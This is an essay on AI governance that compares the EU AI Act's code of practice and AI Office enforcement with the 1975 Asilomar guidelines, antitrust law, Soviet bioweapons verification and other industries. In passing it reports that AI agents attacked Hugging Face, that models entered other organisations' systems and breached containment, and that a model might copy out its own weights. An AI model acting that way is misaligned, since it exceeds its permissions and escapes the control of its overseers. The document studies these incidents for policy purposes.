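The US government also responded differently to the two calls for rules. In 1976 the NIH imposed stricter containment for some experiments than the scientists had recommended. In September 2026 Amodei asked governments to require outside evaluators at every frontier AI company, but Trump chose an accord that lets each company pick its own evaluators.

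## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

A developer that breaks the White House accord faces no penalty. But if it offers its models in Europe, it also has duties under the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026. Independent experts have written a voluntary code of practice that gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act.

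### How a voluntary code can carry legal weight

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every developer of a general-purpose model must keep documentation for the authorities and for businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models so advanced that they may pose "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm, must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model belongs to this group by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations.

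These duties are binding but general. Unlike the Act, the code specifies which tests a developer should run and how many days it has to report an incident. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

Enforcement for signatories focuses on whether they adhere to the code, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). If the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, asks how a developer prevents theft of its model weights, a signatory can point to the security measures the code lists. A developer that has not signed has to show in some other way that its security satisfies the Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see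 EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

A signatory that ignores the code loses this easier route, but could be fined only for breaching the Act. Following the code is not a complete defence either, since *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

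### Nine months of drafting

The Commission appointed the chairs and vice-chairs in autumn 2024. EOC's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a Cypriot notice based on the Commission's announcement, counts 13 independent experts and more than 1,000 other participants. The participants included model developers, smaller businesses, academics, AI safety experts, copyright holders and civil society organisations.

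The experts led four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three dealt with assessing systemic risk, reducing it by technical means, and how companies should organise themselves to manage it. Nine of the 13 experts led these three groups. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical means, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on company governance.

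The experts published a first draft in November 2024, collected comments, and repeated the process twice. With the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they warned that suggestions they had adopted might still be removed, and that some passages might be unchanged only because they had not yet worked on them. For the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they concentrated on simplifying the text and collected comments through a survey until 30 March. Model developers also had separate workshops with the experts.

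The final version of the code appeared on 10 July 2025. Andrews noted in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that this was only three weeks before the duties took effect.

### The safety chapter, from first test to incident report

The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter contains a standard form for documenting a model, including its licence, technical specifications, uses and data. The copyright chapter offers practical ways to comply with EU copyright law. Both are for all developers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, is only for developers of models with systemic risk. Its chairs and vice-chairs expected it to apply to between five and 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the text. They urged the Commission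 to adjust the computing threshold because hundreds of models might exceed it within a few years.

Signatories of this chapter must adopt a safety framework, as several frontier AI companies had already done voluntarily. They must give the AI Office an unredacted copy and reassess the framework at least once a year. The framework must include an estimate of when the company will build a model more dangerous than any it already has.

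Before releasing a model, a signatory must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, such as threats to fundamental rights. For each risk, it works out how the harm could happen, tests the model with state-of-the-art methods, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a numerical range or a word such as "moderate".

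The company then compares the results with risk tiers it defined beforehand. The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or someone gets round its safeguards. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary hold back or recall the model.

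CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that each company decides how much risk is acceptable. It argues that fixing the tiers in advance at least stops a company from adjusting its tolerance just before a release. This is a little too hopeful, because signatories may still change their frameworks, as Anthropic did with a security standard shortly before it released Claude Opus 4. The code would have required Anthropic to explain such a change to the AI Office, but not to get permission.

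The code requires safeguards that can withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, such as jailbreaks. Security plans must cover insiders as well as outside thieves. Models weaker than one that anyone can already download are exempt from the security requirements.

The rules on external evaluators go further than most of the voluntary schemes. A company that releases a model without an outside evaluation must explain in its report to the AI Office why it qualifies for an exception. After release, companies must normally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly, and can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days.

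All this goes into a model report, in which the company justifies its decision to proceed and describes what would invalidate that justification. The report must include all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test, so that officials don't have to rely on the company's summary. For its most capable models, the company normally has to update the report every six months.

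The code also divides responsibility for risk within the company. A board committee or similar body oversees the work, executives in charge of research or products manage the risks, a different executive monitors them, and auditors check that the system works. This resembles the four layers of the White House accord, but under the code the executive who monitors the risks must not also run the business that creates them. In October 2026 the Commission published a report on how to interpret this commitment, with a detailed checklist, apparently because some companies were unsure what to do (European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026)).

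If a model contributes to a serious incident, the company has to send the AI Office an initial report by a deadline that depends on the harm.

| Harm | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

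The time limit for reporting starts when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The company must then report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

### Who signed, and the complaints from both sides

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories. The Commission's list now has 21 that accepted the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. None of the leading Chinese developers is on it. Mistral had still not published a full safety framework in July 2026, but signatories can keep their frameworks largely confidential, so the AI Office may have seen one that the public has not.

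xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright chapter overreached. Meta refused to sign at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. The US administration criticised the code too, according to Bertuzzi.

The main reply to Meta is that signing is voluntary, so a company that finds a measure excessive can reject the code and prove its compliance another way. Any useful guide to a general law also has to contain details that the law leaves out. Still, some of the code's details are substantial additions to the Act, such as the limit on how long a company can delay an evaluator's publication.

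Signing the code may also be less voluntary than it looks. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, reports that the AI Office expects developers to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If he is right, officials are already using the code to assess companies that rejected it.

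Civil society groups had the opposite worry. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, complained that the separate workshops had given model developers privileged access to the drafters. The chairs and vice-chairs describe their chapter as the product of several rounds of feedback from developers, civil society and independent experts, and call it the best framework of its kind in the world. The drafters had good reason to meet the developers and question them closely, since only the developers knew in detail how their tests and security worked, but that would not justify giving other participants less of a hearing.

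The final text gives each side some support. CSET judges that the safety chapter goes beyond current industry practice, which would be surprising if the companies had dictated it. But the companies kept the most important decision, how much risk to accept, and must examine threats to fundamental rights only if their own assessment identifies them. Nobody can tell from the text alone whether the workshops produced either result.

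### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office could not enforce the duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order companies to reduce risks, impose fines and have models taken off the market. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, whereas California's law allows at most $1 million per violation. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the duties.

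These powers took effect on schedule, although the EU postponed other parts of the Act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

The office is small for the job. It has 145 staff, 38 of whom work on AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The code's chairs had wanted 100 in the safety unit. The Commission has proposed hiring 38 more people across the office, if the 2027 budget allows. A panel of 60 independent scientists, appointed in June, advises the office.

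The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that does not answer can receive a second request and then a fine.

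In the autumn the AI Office turned to the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms that the Commission sent formal requests to both companies. It asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since.

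It is not clear how well incident reporting worked in the Hugging Face case. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. According to a Euractiv headline, however, OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI notified the EU after the post was published.

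The investigation may also settle how far the Act applies. Constantin reports that lawyers argue the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's powers. Both companies signed the code, which commits them to managing risk throughout a model's life, including development before release. The Commission can point out that the code bases this commitment on the Act's preamble. But if the lawyers are right, the exemption would cover the stage at which the worst incidents of 2026 began, the companies would have promised more than the Commission can enforce, and Meta's complaint about the code would be partly correct.

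As of early December, the office's known actions against model developers were requests for information. Before the office's powers took effect, researchers and civil society groups had urged the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Firm enforcement could provoke the United States. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

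### The step from expert text to binding condition

The code is AI's closest equivalent so far to the guidelines that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) imposed on its grantees in 1976. In both cases, experts outside the government wrote detailed rules, and a public authority with the power to punish then relied on them.

European legislators created the duties before the experts wrote the code, so the experts knew that officials would be able to use it. The biologists at Asilomar in 1975 had written their rules without knowing who would enforce them. This difference may explain why the code is so much more specific than the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017. It also explains why companies negotiated over the wording for months.

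Far more people took part than in 1975, and the public could read each draft. But most participants could only comment, and 13 people chosen by the Commission decided what to keep, whereas the biologists at Asilomar voted on their statement.

The European rules are stronger than the NIH guidelines in one respect. The AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, regardless of who funds the research, so a developer can avoid it only by staying out of that market.

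The NIH had more control over individual decisions than the AI Office does, because it checked each safety plan in advance against a single set of containment levels. The AI Office has no common scale of risk and does not approve models before their release. It normally receives the model report by the day of release. If the office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company may send a short interim report and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. A model could be in public use for three weeks before officials saw the full test results.

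## Whether the conditions behind Asilomar exist for AI

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) could make biologists follow its 1976 guidelines because it paid for most of their research. Other conditions had helped the biologists agree. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists conditions that participants and observers considered important, including a small field, little commercial involvement, a question that science could address, fear of lawsuits and legislation, and a funder willing to enforce the result. One case can't show which of these were essential, and some of the evidence comes from two of the organisers, Paul Berg and David Baltimore, recalling events forty years later.

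### A small field and a short halt

Only 134 people other than journalists attended the 1975 meeting, and Cobb points out that most molecular biologists took no part in the debate. The British astronomer Martin Rees suspects that the field's small size made a voluntary consensus easier.

Nobody enforced the 1974 moratorium, yet no violations became known. The NIH's power over grants cannot fully explain this, because its guidelines came two years later. Social pressure probably mattered more. The biologists knew one another, and anyone who broke the moratorium would have had to hide the results or publish them and face colleagues' anger.

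AI research is far larger than recombinant DNA research was in 1975. NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, received more than 20,000 papers in 2025. The 1,171 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 outnumber the Asilomar participants by almost nine to one, and they are only some of the employees of a few companies. Social pressure is also weaker when a company can train a model in secret and never publish its methods.

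The length of the halt mattered too. Biologists expected to resume their experiments within months, and Grace reports that the signatories kept the list of deferred experiments short partly so that others would accept it. Josh Thorsteinson, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an effective AI pause would have to last much longer, probably without a set end. This applies to a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, but less to a fixed wait before a company uses a new model in its own research, which is closer to the 1974 moratorium. The designers of a halt can therefore set an end date, although a short halt may not leave enough time to solve the problem.

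### Who pays for the research

No public body funds frontier AI as the NIH funded recombinant DNA research. Martin cites a projection that capital spending on AI could reach 2.5% of US economic output in 2027, or more than $750 billion. The National Science Foundation spends about $9 billion a year across all the sciences. The two figures measure different things, since most of the private money goes into data centres and chips, but frontier research is impossible without those. A condition attached to federal research grants would therefore barely affect the companies developing frontier AI.

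Commercial interest was low in 1975, but scientists from Merck, General Electric and Searle attended the meeting, according to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025). Berg had been horrified to learn of the Stanford patent application. Cobb thinks that if the application had become public before or during the meeting, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich.

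Companies sometimes accept safety rules. Grace reports that biotechnology firms followed the NIH guidelines more rigorously than most universities, even though the guidelines did not bind them. She says the firms had good reasons to comply and more money to spend on safety. Baltimore told her that everyone in the industry obeyed. Yi is much more doubtful that anyone effectively regulated the race to clone the insulin gene. Even if Grace is right, the guidelines mostly required firms to do experiments more carefully, whereas an AI company that delays its best model gives up sales and perhaps its lead.

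Cobb concludes that people should debate a technology before it is commercialized. He thinks it is already too late to do much about AI until its harms become overwhelming. He is too pessimistic about some kinds of rules, since the European Union imposed duties on AI developers after they had become very valuable. But those duties mainly concern testing, reporting and security, and it would be much harder to make such companies stop developing AI.

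### Whether safeguards can contain the hazard

The biologists could use air locks and weakened bacteria, though Grace notes that the bacteria proved hardier than they had believed. Her study uses a thought experiment to show how much such safeguards help. Suppose that organisms escape from laboratories about once a month, and that strict precautions halve the chance of an outbreak. If the organisms cause a brief stomach ache, the precautions prevent half the harm. If a single outbreak would destroy civilisation, the precautions only delay that by about a month.

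AI presents hazards of both kinds. A filter that stops half of all attempts to commit fraud with a chatbot does a lot of good, but monitoring that catches half of a model's attempts to escape human control does much less if one successful escape is enough to cause a catastrophe. The containment levels of 1975 are therefore a better guide to handling misuse that causes limited harm than to preventing the catastrophes that worry many AI researchers most.

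Berg and Baltimore thought the meeting had succeeded largely because it kept to scientific questions and left out disputes about values. AI raises both kinds of question. Engineers can work out how to keep an agent inside a test environment, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should bear in return for faster medical research.

Even on technical matters, the people doing the work may be poor judges of its safety. Berg, Maxine Singer and James Watson noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe but that other people's might not be. Robert Pollack, whose phone call to Berg first raised the alarm, admitted that he would probably have rationalised his worries away if his own research had been at stake. AI companies that assess their own models face the same temptation, with much more money involved.

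### Competition between companies and between states

An AI company that waits could lose customers, staff and investors to its rivals, whereas the risk for a biologist who waited seven months in 1974 was being second to publish.

States have a similar fear. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that many governments now treat safety rules as a handicap in a race for AI dominance. He thinks this is a mistake even as a way to win that race, because the lead a country gains by dropping safeguards does not last. By his account, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months.

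Abiri is right that a lead of a few months is a poor reason to give up lasting protections. But the same figures could make a government afraid to slow down, since a rival just behind could soon be ahead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model of technology races in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous.

Another difficulty is that China, which has far less computing power than the United States, could see a freeze on AI as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. One explanation for its failure, in Hatz's review, is that the Soviet Union saw the plan as just such an attempt. In return for a freeze on AI, American negotiators would probably have to offer China something, such as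 a share in the benefits of AI or limits that bind the leader more tightly.

### Antitrust law

The biologists of 1974 could agree to postpone experiments without much legal worry because, unlike AI companies, they were not selling competing products. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and US courts treat a deal among competitors to limit output as illegal almost automatically. If three AI companies agreed to release no new models for six months, their customers would have less choice, as they would under a cartel, even if the companies sincerely wanted to prevent a disaster.

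A safety motive might not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics barred members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous construction. The court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that engineers who disagreed should take their case to the legislature.

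Antitrust law is less of an obstacle to more modest forms of cooperation. When companies share warnings about vulnerabilities or develop safety tests together, courts generally weigh the benefits against any harm to competition. A company can also slow down alone, as Anthropic did in November 2026. ABC News reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety. That is true of steps OpenAI takes alone, but not of the joint limits on the rate of progress that Dario Amodei proposed.

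Congress could exempt such an agreement from antitrust law, or the government could set the limit itself, so that rivals would be following a rule rather than making a deal. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out certain voluntary agreements sponsored by the government for national defence. Either way, the companies need the government's help to adopt a shared limit, which the biologists did through a letter to *Science*.

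### The Soviet programme and the problem of verification

The Soviet Union was preparing to use engineered organisms as weapons while Western biologists were working out how to contain them in the laboratory. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, places the Soviet decision between 1969 and 1971. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering had military value. He is said, perhaps apocryphally, to have remarked that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one new weapon. Several former weapons scientists thought he cared more about gaining power and money for Soviet biology than about the weapons.

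The United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969, but this did not reassure Soviet officials. In August 1972 a delegation visited former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and the Soviet health minister complained that the visit was superficial. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention that year and then violated it for about two decades.

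Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation with 52 sites. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, estimates that the whole system employed at least 50,000 people at its height, and that genuine civilian research never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site. Western experts persuaded their governments that the programme was real only in the years after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected in 1989.

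Some members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in the weapons programme, according to Cobb. Jacobsen (2026), in *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen’s Biological War*, quotes Baltimore's later admission: "We believed, somewhat naively, that there was a treaty that everyone held to."

The biologists wrote the Asilomar rules to prevent accidents and had left weapons off the agenda, so the Soviet case was not a failure of those rules. But an international limit on AI would have to work against a government that wanted to cheat. The Soviet case suggests that signing an agreement is not enough, that unilateral restraint may not convince the other side, and that civilian work can provide excellent cover. AI work is at least as easy to disguise, because a company can use the same chips to serve customers and to train a dangerous model.

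AI is easier to inspect than biology in one respect, because the largest AI data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide, while a biological weapons plant can look like a vaccine factory from outside. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) would build on this with a treaty that caps the scale of training and enforces the cap by tracking AI chips and verifying what their owners use them for. Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but acknowledge that the political will does not exist and that better training methods could weaken it. If such methods halved the computing power needed each year, a developer could train a model as capable as today's with an eighth as much after three years. The cap would have to keep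 falling, and smaller data centres would become worth inspecting.

### Two industries and a summit on gene editing

The US chemical industry is a good test of rules without penalties. Its trade association started the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains that when self-regulation fails, the whole industry may suffer. Each firm is therefore tempted to benefit from the industry's better reputation and leave the expensive work to others.

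In 2000 King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined whether this happened. They used government data on toxic releases from US chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for the toxicity of the chemicals, the size of each plant and its part of the industry. Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. Because firms chose whether to join, the comparison cannot prove that membership slowed their improvement, but it gives no sign that the programme helped. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

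Defenders of Responsible Care answered that the programme had changed. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Terry Yosie of the trade association pointed to a modernised management system and a mandatory security programme with outside verification. The reply is fair, but it suggests that the original version lacked something important. The White House accord of 2026 has outside auditors, which the early Responsible Care did not, but it too lacks penalties.

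Nuclear power companies were more successful. After the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, inspect and grade every US nuclear plant. The institute shares the grades privately with the industry's chief executives, and a plant with a poor grade may pay more for insurance. The political scientist Joseph Rees called the companies "hostages of each other", because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

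Peer pressure still needed government support. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the institute had criticised the management for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then pressed the owner's board for change, and the company's top executives left.

AI companies depend on each other's safety to some extent, since a disaster caused by one model could bring restrictions on all of them. But most nuclear utilities of the time had regional monopolies, so a manager could teach another utility how to run a reactor more safely without losing customers. An AI company that explains its safeguards may reveal valuable methods to competitors. A similar institute for AI would need strict confidentiality rules and a regulator that could close down the worst performer.

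Gene editing is closer to the original Asilomar. In December 2015 the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington, and David Baltimore chaired the organising committee. The organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed it was appropriate, but they said laboratory research could continue.

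Three years later He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Some American scientists had known of his plans and objected in private, as Pollack had objected to Berg's experiment in 1971, but unlike Berg, He went ahead. Chinese investigators reported that he had raised his own money and deliberately avoided supervision, which put him beyond the kind of control that the NIH had used. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

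A norm can still be useful after one person breaks it. Cobb notes that later summits have also opposed heritable human genome editing and that it is illegal in most countries. For AI, the important question is how much damage one violator can do. He Jiankui harmed the interests of a few children, but a company that ignored an agreed limit on self-improving AI might endanger everyone.

### Few companies and scarce chips

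In some ways AI should be easier to control than recombinant DNA. Berg told Grace that soon after his laboratory's first experiments, a better method let people without special skills join DNA using materials that anyone could buy. Nobody can train a frontier model that way. Only a few companies have the money, and they depend on even fewer suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. Fewer executives would have to agree to a pause than biologists did in 1974.

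This advantage is greatest before a model exists. Once someone has published or stolen its weights, people can run it with far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it.

Expert opinion has also shifted since 2015, when Grace found that leaders in AI were less alarmed about their field than leaders in recombinant DNA research had been about theirs, and that AI researchers seldom led the efforts to reduce the risk. Some of the best-known AI researchers and the heads of several leading companies have since called for restraint. Although the incentive to race remains, a government that wanted to impose limits could now expect some support from the industry.

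An analogy can be useful without matching closely. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. She found that writers often use the comparison to describe strategic problems more precisely, to learn from failed policies, or to get ambitious proposals considered, and none of these uses requires the two technologies to be very similar. Similarly, Asilomar's principle of matching safeguards to the estimated risk is sensible whether or not AI researchers form a small community. But it would be a mistake to infer that scientists' agreement will be enough for AI because it was nearly enough in 1975.

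### What policy could supply

| Condition | Could policy create it for AI? |
|---|---|
| A small field | No, but few companies can train the largest models |
| Little commercial interest | No, but fines and liability can make carelessness less profitable |
| A body with leverage | Yes, through access to markets, government contracts or chips |
| Safeguards that work | Partly; governments can pay for research but cannot guarantee results |
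| A short halt with an end | Yes, by law or by agreement |
| Legal freedom for rivals to agree | Yes, through an exemption or a government rule |
| Trust between rival states | Not directly, but verification reduces the need for it |

Most comparisons with Asilomar give too little attention to liability. Grace reports that the law professor Roger Dworkin's talk on liability, on the last night of the 1975 meeting, frightened the audience and encouraged them to produce recommendations the next day. Legislators could give AI executives a similar reason to act by making clear who pays when an autonomous agent causes damage. Liability would do less to prevent a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for, so governments would still need to be able to stop dangerous work beforehand.

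Control over chips could provide that power without a grant-making agency. A government could allow only companies that accept inspections to buy chips in large quantities. The United States could do this for its own companies without waiting for China. But it would have to act while frontier training still needs huge numbers of chips, because each improvement in efficiency lets more developers work below the government's limit.
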